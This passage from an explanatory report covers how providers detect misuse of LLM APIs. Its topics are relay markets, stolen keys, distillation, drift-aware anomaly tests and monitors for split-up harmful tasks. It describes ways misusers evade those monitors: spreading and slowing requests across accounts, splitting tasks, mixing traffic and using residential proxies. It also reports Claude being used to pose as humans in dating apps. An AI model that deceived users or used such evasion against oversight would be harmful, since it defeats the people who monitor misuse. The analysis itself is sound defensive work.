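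*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists several trades that support relays: account farms that create accounts in bulk, platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, resellers of unused allowances, brokers who create false identities, and payment processors. The relay software is free. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that most relays he read about use one-api or its offshoot new-api, both legitimate tools for sharing requests among accounts. The security company SOCRadar cites an audit by the German research centre CISPA in which 11 of 17 unofficial services ran on one of these two tools.

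Resellers can charge far less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, according to a passage from the firm Vectoral quoted by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $60, or less than 2% of the official price. The seller that Okta examined charged 5–15% of the official price. Free trials, stolen cards and unprotected support bots help explain such prices, as do *chargebacks*, in which a customer uses the service and then has the bank cancel the payment.

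Anthropic reported that some relays also make money by saving their customers' exchanges and selling them to AI companies, and that SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought this way. It also accused MiniMax of running a relay through a shell company. That relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which would be odd if the business only wanted to sell access.

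#### How many relays there are

Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*). Some reports of the market's size give the earlier figure and others the later one. Markovic doesn't say how much of the growth came from new relays and how much from further searching.

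Neither figure is a count of businesses or customers. One operator can run many servers, and the software is free for anyone to install, so some servers may serve only a group of friends. A program called sub2api ran on 9,456 of the first 10,867 servers, and its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, ran on 1,353. A search for these two programs could easily miss a relay that runs private software.

Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States, uploading about 14 terabytes over eight days and downloading more than seven. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read any prompts and didn't claim to have found distillation. The ratio is weak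 evidence because ordinary programming would also involve far more uploading than downloading. A coding tool resends whole files and the earlier conversation with every step and may get back only a few lines.

The company gave the relays' addresses to the affected providers. That should help with relays that contact a provider directly, but an operator can hide its server behind another address. Seven of 26 businesses that sponsor sub2api sell *residential proxies*, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes.

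#### What buyers receive

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each relay factual questions that the real model answers correctly but cheaper models tend to miss, then compared the answers with the official API's. Seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference.

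When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. A flag doesn't prove that the relay had swapped the model, since changed settings or stored answers could also cause one.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. In the first round, four relays returned commands for outside tools even though the request had forbidden them. But they confirmed no harmful additions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so the cheap Chinese relays may be better or worse.

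#### Why mixed traffic hides people

A relay's customers are hard to tell apart because the provider sees only the relay. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 20 requests a day, and the relay divides them evenly among 200 accounts. Each account then sends 100 requests a day on all sorts of subjects. If one customer starts sending 2,000 a day to collect training data, each account's daily total rises by about ten, well within normal variation. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, notes that such mixing makes malicious activity hard to detect.

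The provider's best chance is probably to pool the accounts' traffic and then divide it by content. In the pooled traffic, the 2,000 similar requests would stand out against 20,000 mixed ones. Long conversations can also help, because each request normally repeats the earlier turns. If the model's answer to one account appears in a request from another, the relay has probably moved a single conversation between them. To check for this, the provider would have to keep the answers, or at least hashes of them, for a while.

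### Stolen keys

Some of the accounts behind a relay belong to honest developers whose API keys have been stolen. Anthropic described an operator, suspected of working with the criminal group ShinyHunters, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. Such a search would easily find the API key of a recipe app that attached it on the phone instead of on the developer's server. In other break-ins by the same loose group, attackers stole AI keys from companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

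As with cloned phones, a usage profile may well detect the theft of a developer's key. But account linking can harm the developer. If the thief sends requests from a server that also uses fifty fraudulent accounts, the graph will place the developer's account in the thief's group. The provider should cancel the key and warn the developer, but a rule that banned whole groups would also close the developer's account.

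### Finding the people behind one account

If the developer is honest, the simplest way to tell apart the users behind its account is the optional end-user identifier, which also lets the provider build a usage profile for each person. The identifier may not link one person's use of two applications. It will match if both developers hash the person's email address in the same way, but not if each adds its own secret before hashing.

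A dishonest developer can give all users the same identifier, invent a new one for each request, or split one heavy user's requests across a hundred identifiers. Crude versions of this leave traces. Real applications have a few heavy users, many light ones, and some who return the following week. If no identifier ever appears twice, or if one supposed person writes in six languages on the same afternoon, the provider has reason to doubt the whole set. More careful fakes would be hard to detect. A relay already has an accurate list of its users, because sub2api includes separate accounts and billing for each customer, but it has no reason to share that list.

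Even accurate end-user identifiers can point to the victims of misuse instead of the people responsible. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people while advertising the service as fully human. At least 25,000 real people talked to these personas in two weeks, and identifiers for the apps' end users would have given Anthropic a list of these victims. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

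Another approach is to check the customer's identity. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the account holder to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters were exploiting most. A check can link accounts opened with the same identity document and gives investigators a name, but it doesn't show who sends the requests. Honest customers may also object on privacy grounds.

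Sellers in the relay market already offer ways around such checks, including people who provide their own faces or other biometric data. The checks still make each account more expensive. Say a false identity costs $20 and a new account comes with $100 of free credit. The seller makes a profit if the account lasts, and loses money if the provider closes it after $10 of use. Identity checks therefore work much better alongside quick detection than alone.

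Licensed resellers put the provider one step further from the end user, because the account is in the reseller's name. A contract could require the reseller to verify its customers, send a stable identifier for each, keep logs for a set period and help with investigations. The reseller could then tell the provider which customer was responsible for misuse. But a dishonest reseller could invent customers, just as a dishonest developer can invent end users, so the provider would need to audit some of the customers.

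One of Anthropic's biology cases shows what can happen when intermediaries don't provide enough information. A platform served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform reached Claude through services that kept no record of prompts, and its developers used relays and false accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the platform. The developers were back within days, and the researchers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't say what its contracts required those partners to know about their customers.

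## Telling legitimate change from repurposing

Even when a provider knows which accounts belong together, it can misread a change in how they use the model. If the recipe assistant starts sending more code than usual, somebody may have repurposed it, or its developer may have added a feature that needs code. Either change can last for months, and a usage profile built from earlier traffic would flag both. Fraud detectors have the same problem when customers' habits change, and much of the research on it uses the term "concept drift".

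### Changes in requests and changes in their meaning

A detector takes some measured features of a request, written x, such as its length and whether it contains code. From these it estimates the probability that the request is misuse. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define *concept drift* between two times as a change in the joint distribution of features and true answers. For at least some x,

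P₀(x, misuse) ≠ P₁(x, misuse)

The joint probability equals P(x) × P(misuse given x), so either factor can change. *Virtual drift* is a change in P(x), the mix of requests that arrive. *Real drift* is a change in P(misuse given x), so the same kind of request should now get a different answer. Gama and colleagues illustrate real drift with someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. Once she has bought one, articles about flats stop being relevant and articles about holiday homes become relevant, even if the news stays the same.

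The recipe assistant has virtual drift every November, when more people ask about turkey and cook for more guests, but a question about turkey is no more suspicious than it was in October.

As an example of real drift, suppose that two of the assistant's usual 200 daily requests with code, or 1%, are misuse. A script then adds 60 programming requests a day. Now 62 of 260 are misuse, so a request with code is about 24 times as likely to be misuse as before. If the extra 60 had come from cooks using a new feature, only two of the 260, or 0.8%, would be misuse. In both cases the share of code in the traffic rises from 1% to about 1.3%, so a provider that measures only that share can't tell which has happened. Methods for handling real drift therefore usually depend on eventually finding out which predictions were right.

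### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift can be sudden, gradual (the old and new patterns alternate before the new one takes over), incremental (the pattern changes in many small steps), or recurring (an old pattern comes back). Gama and colleagues distinguish these from an outlier, such as a single odd day, to which a detector should not adapt.

| Pattern | Legitimate cause | Misuse with the same pattern |
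|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The developer releases a new feature | A thief starts using a stolen key |
| Gradual | Users try the feature, go back to their old habits, and eventually switch | A relay uses the account on some days, then on most days |
| Incremental | The application gains a few users every day | The owner of a script shares it with a few more friends each week |
| Recurring | Holiday cooks return every November | A script that does programming homework runs only in term time |

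The pattern is therefore poor evidence of the cause, but it affects which records the provider should keep. When a change recurs every year, last November's daily counts are a better guide to this November than October's are, and they take up almost no storage. An assistant launched in the spring has no counts from last November, so the provider would have to use other recipe assistants' records.

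### Late answers about selected cases

Card companies get far more confirmed answers than model providers do, but most arrive late. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the system they describe, simple rules block the most obvious frauds and a classifier ranks the remaining payments. Investigators then phone the holders of the riskiest cards and label those cards' recent payments as genuine or fraudulent. The researchers call these labels feedback and assume investigators can check 100 cards a day.

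Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge, sometimes weeks later. After a set period, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine. A fraudulent payment that both the classifier and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

Feedback is recent, but it covers only cards the classifier already suspected. The delayed labels cover nearly everything, but they were at least a week old in the main experiments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on 15 days of feedback and another on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities for each payment. The table gives their average results for 2014–15. The last column shows the chance that a classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

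| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every recent payment, labelled correctly at once (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds mixed in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

Mixing the labels made the feedback much less useful, because the delayed labels far outnumbered it. The separate classifiers found more fraudulent cards than even the impossible classifier. Investigators see only the top of the list, so training on cases that look equally risky helps. But the classifier trained on feedback alone was the worst at ranking payments in general.

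The researchers also joined months that were far apart to create a sudden change. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the separate classifiers and by 12.5% for the one with only delayed labels. In another comparison, on the 2014–15 data with labels 15 days late, daily retraining on delayed labels helped very little. The retrained classifier found 24 fraudulent cards a day, against 23 for one that was never updated and 38 for the separate pair. (One sentence in the paper puts the never-updated classifier ahead, but the results table puts it behind.)

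A model provider can collect the same kind of feedback, but it would get hardly any of the delayed labels. Few people report misuse of a model, so if the provider assumed that unreported use was honest, almost every case its reviewers missed would train the detector to ignore similar cases. When a victim reports misuse after two months, the provider may already have deleted the prompts. A phone call is also less conclusive, because the developer of a cover application has good reason to lie, whereas a cardholder knows whether she made a payment and has good reason to say so. Even with a full record, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether an application has been repurposed, as with the maths tutor's birthday poem.

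Reviewers could check some accounts that look ordinary, just to learn from them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought this unrealistic for card fraud, because each such check would displace a riskier one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless drew its feedback from active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people label. A model provider has more reason to make some of these checks, because no cardholder will later report what its reviewers missed.

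The provider can at least track how often its flags turn out to be wrong. If reviewers normally reject 40 of every 100 flags, chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about five. A jump to 55 rejections would be strong evidence that the flagged pattern no longer indicates misuse as reliably as it did. The check covers only flagged accounts, so it would not detect a new kind of misuse that raises no flags.

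### Adding up small differences

The script that adds 60 requests with code raises the assistant's daily count by one standard deviation. A rule that raises an alarm at three standard deviations would wait for a day with 380 such requests, and the new average is only 260. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive days instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the day's standard score, S starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each day pulls the sum down, so ordinary variation rarely builds up. The sum also never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift to be detected. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and h is often set to 5.

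After the script starts, the first ten days might look like this:

| Day | Requests with code | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 248 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 296 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 212 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 278 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 260 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 314 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 224 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 266 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 242 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 284 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

No day's count comes near 380, but S passes 5 on the tenth day. These counts are invented, but the delay is typical. The averages in the next table come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP. Both tests here detect falls as well as rises.

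| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Days to an alarm, three-deviation test | Days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects the script about four times as fast as the daily test and raises fewer false alarms. The daily test is slightly faster for very large shifts, and Bourazas notes that people often run both.

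A provider interested only in increases can use the one-sided version above. According to tables from the software company SAS, it takes the same 10.4 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with about 931 days between false alarms. With 10,000 such accounts, that would still mean about 11 false alarms a day.

The real number would be higher, because these tables assume that each day is independent of the last. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 days gave one every 38 when half of each day's departure from the average carried over into the next. Recipes that stay popular for a few days would have this effect. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from the days before it and run the test on the prediction errors.

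### The same alarm with an innocent cause

Now suppose there was no script, and on day 1 the developer instead released a meal planner that turns a week's dinners into a spreadsheet, with formulas that add up the shopping. About 60 users a day try it, and each request contains code. The daily counts could match those in the table, and S would again reach 5.4 on day 10. The test uses only the counts, so no choice of k or h can distinguish the planner from the script.

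The provider needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, and CUSUM suggests when to look for it. The change probably began just after the last day on which S was zero, which here means day 1. That date is approximate, so events within several days of it are worth considering. In one of Bourazas's simulated examples, the shift came at the 11th sample, but the rule would have placed it at the eighth.

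A change to the system prompt is probably the most useful event to look for. If the developer had added an instruction about spreadsheets on day 1, the planner would be a good explanation. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of lasting rises like this one are innocent, and that the prompt changes at about the right time in 60% of innocent cases and 5% of misuse cases. With a matching change, the probability of misuse falls from 5% to about 0.4%. Without one, it rises only to about 11%, because many innocent rises have other causes, such as a blogger's tip.

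How the prompt changed matters too. A new release normally replaces the old instructions in all of the application's requests, perhaps over a few days as people update the app. Someone with a stolen key is more likely to send a second, unrelated prompt while the application keeps using the old one. A script that sends requests through the developer's own endpoint may leave the prompt unchanged.

An app store release note can confirm that the meal planner exists and when it came out. It is weaker evidence about who sent the extra requests, since a developer can release a real feature in the same week that someone with a script finds the endpoint. The provider should also check that the new requests look like meal plans and come from many end users.

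If other recipe assistants show the same rise, the cause is probably innocent, such as a holiday, but a new public tool for getting free access to the underlying models might also affect several of them at once. A rise in only one assistant is weak evidence either way, because a new feature or a stolen key would affect only that application.

The provider can also ask the developer what changed. An honest developer can explain the change in a sentence, and one whose key has been stolen will be glad to hear about it. Asking does alert a dishonest developer that the provider is watching, but the developer then has to give an answer that the provider can check. If the developer says a new meal planner caused the rise, the extra requests should mostly concern meals, and they should fall when the feature is switched off. Developers could also announce large changes in advance, with an estimate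 of the extra traffic, which would be even less work as long as the provider still checked the claim.

### How quickly ordinary use changes

These questions are hard to manage because the use of language models changes very quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the reseller OpenRouter. Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Models from MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic within a quarter. Use jumped when important open models came out, and the increases lasted beyond the first weeks, so CUSUM would not distinguish them from other lasting shifts.

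OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may change more than a typical developer with one provider. But Aubakirova and colleagues also report growing use of agents. The investment firm a16z, which published the study with OpenRouter, says this shift is already visible in production traffic. According to XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*, a summary of the study, input tokens quadrupled and output tokens tripled in a year, mainly because of programming.

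Upgrading an honest recipe assistant to an agent could make it look repurposed. Suppose the new version plans a week of meals, checks prices and fills a shopping basket. One question from a cook might now produce a dozen requests, each containing the results of the earlier steps. Prompts become longer, structured commands to the shop's software raise the share of code, and some jobs run overnight. All of these were listed earlier as possible signs of a script or relay. Misuse is changing quickly too, judging by the growth in new freeloading projects during 2026.

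### How fast a profile should learn

Eventually the provider has to accept the meal planner as normal, or the assistant will keep raising alarms. The simplest way is to move the profile's average a little towards each new day, much as Burge and Shawe-Taylor's phone profiles moved towards each new call:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × today's count

When a is large, older data quickly loses its influence on the profile. Gama and colleagues describe the same trade-off for detectors trained on a window of recent data. A short window adapts to changes faster, but a long one works better while nothing changes.

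TheLLM provider's choice of a can determine whether it notices the script at all. If a is 0.1, the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new level each day. The script's requests exceed the average by 60 on the first day, 54 on the second and 49 on the third. Within eight days the average has adjusted to the misuse so much that the excess is less than half a standard deviation, and S begins to fall. Without daily noise, S would peak at about 1.7, so the test will probably never raise an alarm.

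If a is 0.01, S passes 5 after about 12 days, only slightly later than with a fixed average. But a legitimate application that quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month. At that rate, the assistant's 200 requests with code would rise by 24 in the first month, or 0.8 a day. If the count kept rising by 0.8 a day, the slow profile would eventually lag 80 requests behind it. That is more than the 60-request jump that the provider set the test to catch, so healthy growth would set off the alarm repeatedly. The fast profile would lag by only eight requests.

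| Value of a | Script adds 60 requests a day | Honest use grows by 0.8 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Probably no alarm | Lags by 8; few alarms |
| 0.03 | Alarm after about 18 days | Lags by 27; an alarm roughly every 50 days |
| 0.01 | Alarm after about 12 days | Lags by up to 80; repeated alarms |

The middle value catches the script in this example, but an alarm every 50 days on each of thousands of growing accounts would be far too many. The middle value would also miss a somewhat smaller script, or one whose owner deliberately increased its use slowly.

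A provider that keeps both a fast and a slow profile, as the phone system did, doesn't have to choose a single speed of updating. Gama and colleagues describe a method that predicts with a stable model trained on a long history and detects change with a second model trained on recent data. When the recent model becomes clearly more accurate, it replaces the stable one. A model provider usually can't measure accuracy that quickly, because it lacks the labels. It could still investigate when the two profiles diverge, and leave the slow profile unchanged until somebody has explained the difference. If the explanation is the meal planner, the provider can restart the profile from the release date. If it is a stolen key, the provider should remove the thief's traffic from the record so that the owner's profile stays accurate.

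Explaining changes takes time, though. If each of 10,000 accounts had four legitimate lasting changes a year, the provider would have to explain about 110 a day, ten times the number of chance alarms calculated above. It would probably have to save its reviewers for changes with no obvious cause and automatically accept the clearest cases, such as a rise that follows a new system prompt and is spread over many established end users.

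## How watched users adapt

Unlike a developer releasing a meal planner, someone running a script against the recipe assistant may well design the script around the provider's detector, by noticing which requests stop working and changing the next ones. Methods for concept drift allow data to change over time, but, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), they don't allow the change to depend on the detector itself.

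### The price of a disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides count costs. Blocking a real email costs the filter 10 to 1,000 times as much as letting a spam message through. The spammer gains when spam arrives and pays for each change made to disguise it. The filter is a simple one, called naive Bayes, that adds up evidence from individual words:

score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate))

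Here each xᵢ is the presence or absence of one word, and the filter blocks any message that scores above a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the score down to the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if that effort is less than the delivered message is worth. Suppose a delivered message is worth the effort of adding 20 words, and each innocent-looking word lowers the score by 0.5. A message 6 points over the threshold needs 12 extra words, so the spammer adds them, but a message 15 points over needs 30, so the spammer gives up.

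The filter can then allow for this. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the results with the lowest penalty for blocking real email:

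| Filter and spam | Spam missed, of 481 | Real email blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, undisguised spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguise, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguise, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Ordinary drift reduced the filters' performance far less. Filters trained on this mailing list and tested on a different collection of email did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection.

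The recovery from 481 misses to 93 is impressive, but the filter was given exact information about how much each change burdened the spammer and how the spammer would choose. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable state. Words that helped disguise spam became signs of it, so the spammer stopped using them until they looked innocent and were useful again. A provider should therefore be slow to delete an old rule just because it no longer catches anyone.

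### Cheap features and costly ones

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change the features a classifier uses to judge them, without necessarily breaking any rules. In its example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because this predicts success, and parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books.

In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and an applicant with features x may present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the applicant makes the change if it costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants decisions that are right for the original x. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for costs of the form

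c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

which covers cases where each state has a price and the applicant pays the difference. The method sets a single threshold high enough to allow for gaming. If the school wants children with a true score above 10, measured in units of cost, it asks for 12. Those above 10 can afford to reach 12, and the rest can't. However, an honest child with a score of 11 now has to game the rule as well. In the same way, a provider that demanded more evidence of normal use would be giving extra work to small honest developers.

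The researchers tested the method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. By hand, they assigned a rough penalty to each change a spammer might make. The penalty was low for writing a longer review and high for removing a web address or phone number, because the spam would then lose its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed penalties were partly wrong.

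The same distinction is useful for wrappers. Some features a provider can measure have little to do with the actor's goal, while others are hard to change without giving up part of it.

| Feature | What it costs the actor to change |
|---|---|
| Headers, the fields in which a program describes itself | Very little, though the details have to agree with each other |
| Hours of use | Some delay |
| Wording of prompts | Little, because a program can reword them |
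| Requests per account | More accounts |
| Total requests | Fewer answers to sell or train on |
| The work itself | The answers the actor wanted |

A user's goal determines which features of their traffic are hard to give up. A relay needs volume but can carry any kind of request, while someone writing fraudulent letters needs a particular kind of answer but may not need many. Anthropic describes the hallmarks of distillation as massive volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. These are fairly good signals because a company that gave them up would get less of the training data it wanted. However, mixing in unrelated requests can hide them, and a relay can do this at no extra cost because its other customers pay for those requests.

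### Spreading and slowing

An actor can evade detection by spreading its work over many accounts or applications, slowing it down, imitating normal use, or splitting a task into parts that look harmless. The first two methods work well together.

The recipe assistant usually receives 200 requests with code a day, with a standard deviation of 60. A script that added 15 a day would raise the count by a quarter of a standard deviation. The cumulative sum test, with the same settings as before, would take about 140 days on average to detect this, and by then the script would have received 2,100 answers. Even a version tuned for such a small shift would take about 80 days if it gave no more false alarms than before.

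Fifteen answers a day are of very little use, but the same actor could use 1,000 similar applications and get 15,000. The provider can respond by adding up the counts across applications. Together the applications would normally send 200,000 requests with code a day, and if their daily variations were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 60 × √1,000, or about 1,900. The extra 15,000 would put the total nearly eight standard deviations above normal, so the provider could notice it on the first day.

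Real applications don't vary independently, because holidays and popular recipes affect many of them at once. With n applications and a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

60 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.1 this is about 19,000, ten times the earlier figure. The extra requests would then equal only 0.8 standard deviations, and the test would need about two weeks, still far less than 140 days. The provider could improve the test by first subtracting the changes that affect all cooking applications, including those outside the group.

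Pooling fails more seriously if the provider adds up requests from the wrong applications. Someone who used a flower shop's chatbot, a maths tutor and 998 other unrelated services would leave the provider no obvious group of applications to examine. Adding up requests from every application wouldn't help much, because programming tools send so much code that 15,000 more requests would go unnoticed. A provider also can't count requests sent to its competitors.

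Slowing down has a drawback too. At 15,000 requests a day, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would take almost two and a half years, long after the model being copied had become obsolete. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would take ten days. Limits on speed are therefore an obstacle to the largest campaigns but may barely affect smaller ones.

### Splitting a task

A phishing campaign needs a web page that looks like a company's login screen and an email that leads people to it. Web designers often make login pages, and companies often send emails about passwords. If a user requests the page in one conversation and the email in another, a monitor that checks each conversation separately may flag neither.

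Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests is easiest to detect within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring set-ups on conversations with AI agents. In 582 of these, a user reached a harmful goal through a median of seven requests. With false positives limited to 10%, a monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

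The monitors were much worse at judging when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completed the goal. The monitor with 96% recall raised its first flag within this period in only 17% of the harmful conversations, and the best set-up did so in 50%. Most of the other flags came too early. This is a serious problem for a program that blocks conversations automatically, but less serious for one that selects accounts for review. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers say that good results on them don't establish how well a monitor would work against a deliberate opponent.

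A user can also start a new session for each part of a harmful project. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had experts list the components of a harmful project, such as a page that collects passwords. A language model reads the answers from each session and ticks off any component they contain. The ticks stay on the user's record however many innocent sessions follow, and the system flags the user when enough of a list is complete. It found 75.0% of the harmful cases in a set of 336 scenarios, while a detector that judged sessions one at a time found 44.6%. The system can find only the kinds of project whose components experts have already listed, and the tests covered two kinds.

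The method also depends on a reliable user ID. *Magnet* leaves the use of several accounts to future work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests defences that track a user's earlier requests, also assumes a stable identifier and notes that attackers may change accounts. Conversely, if a recipe assistant sends no end-user identifiers, the model provider would put all of its users' requests on one record, and components requested by different people could eventually complete a list.

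*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to work without links between accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. If several moderately suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. This can work because the parts of a task often keep traces of its goal, even after someone has disguised each part. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

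The researchers hid split-up hacking exercises in simulated traffic. With ten times as much innocent traffic as harmful, their system caught between 81% and 87% of the campaigns while refusing something in about 2% to 3% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 times as much innocent traffic, their system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The system's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

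Six people who knew exactly how the system worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that different vocabulary could scatter related requests among several groups, so Brown and colleagues changed the system to search neighbouring groups as well. An unexpected benefit of the exercise was that the system also caught ordinary attempts to get round the model's safety rules, because people reused variations of the same attempt under different user IDs. But the researchers acknowledge that someone who works hard enough to disguise their requests can still complete part of a task.

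All of this is expensive if a second language model has to read every step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small classifier to read the main model's internal activity as it works. With the classifier and a text monitor each set to flag at most 5% of innocent records in a validation set, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, against 72.7% for the text monitor. It reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% when run on its own extra processor. The team built the classifier for its own company's model, so other providers might not get the same results. Still, the results suggest that a provider could afford to check every request for at least some kinds of harm.

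### The attack on Vercel's chatbot

On April 12, 2026, traffic to Vercel's documentation chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate, the estimate of more than $10,000 a day implies a little over half a cent per answer. But the peak didn't last. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of automated requests over two days, and at that price even 900,000 answers would have cost about $5,000.

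Many websites limit how many requests they accept from each network address. If Vercel had allowed ten a minute, an attacker could have sent 1,300 a minute from 130 addresses without exceeding the limit. The requests came through residential proxies, which use the addresses of home internet connections, and Vercel says attackers obtain such addresses by the thousand. With 5,000 of them, each address would have sent one request about every four minutes, less often than a person with a difficult question might. A much lower limit would have blocked real readers of the documentation.

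Vercel's solution is to check every request for signs of automation, rather than checking once when a visitor arrives or signs up. If getting past a check costs an attacker b and allows n requests, each request costs b/n. If b is one cent, an attacker who gets 1,000 answers from one session pays a thousandth of a cent for each, but would pay a full cent for each if every request were checked. Vercel estimates that attackers could resell stolen answers for 5% to 10% of the official price. An answer officially priced at half a cent would then sell for at most a twentieth of a cent, so checking every request would make reselling it unprofitable.

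Vercel also applies the argument to expensive answers, where it is weaker. If a single prompt to an agent costs $2, a reseller charging 10% of that receives 20 cents and can easily afford to spend a cent getting past the check. The argument depends on whether b is large compared with the resale price, and Vercel gives no figure for b.

Vercel sells a tool for this called BotID, which uses technology from the security company Kasada and runs a program in the visitor's browser to distinguish people from bots. Vercel reports that BotID blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes of the spike and that traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. The return to normal is reasonable evidence that BotID worked, since thousands of missed requests would have shown up in the total. But Vercel doesn't say how many real readers BotID blocked. A check like this is mainly useful to developers,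 because a model provider usually doesn't see the end user's browser.

### Independent tests of bot detection

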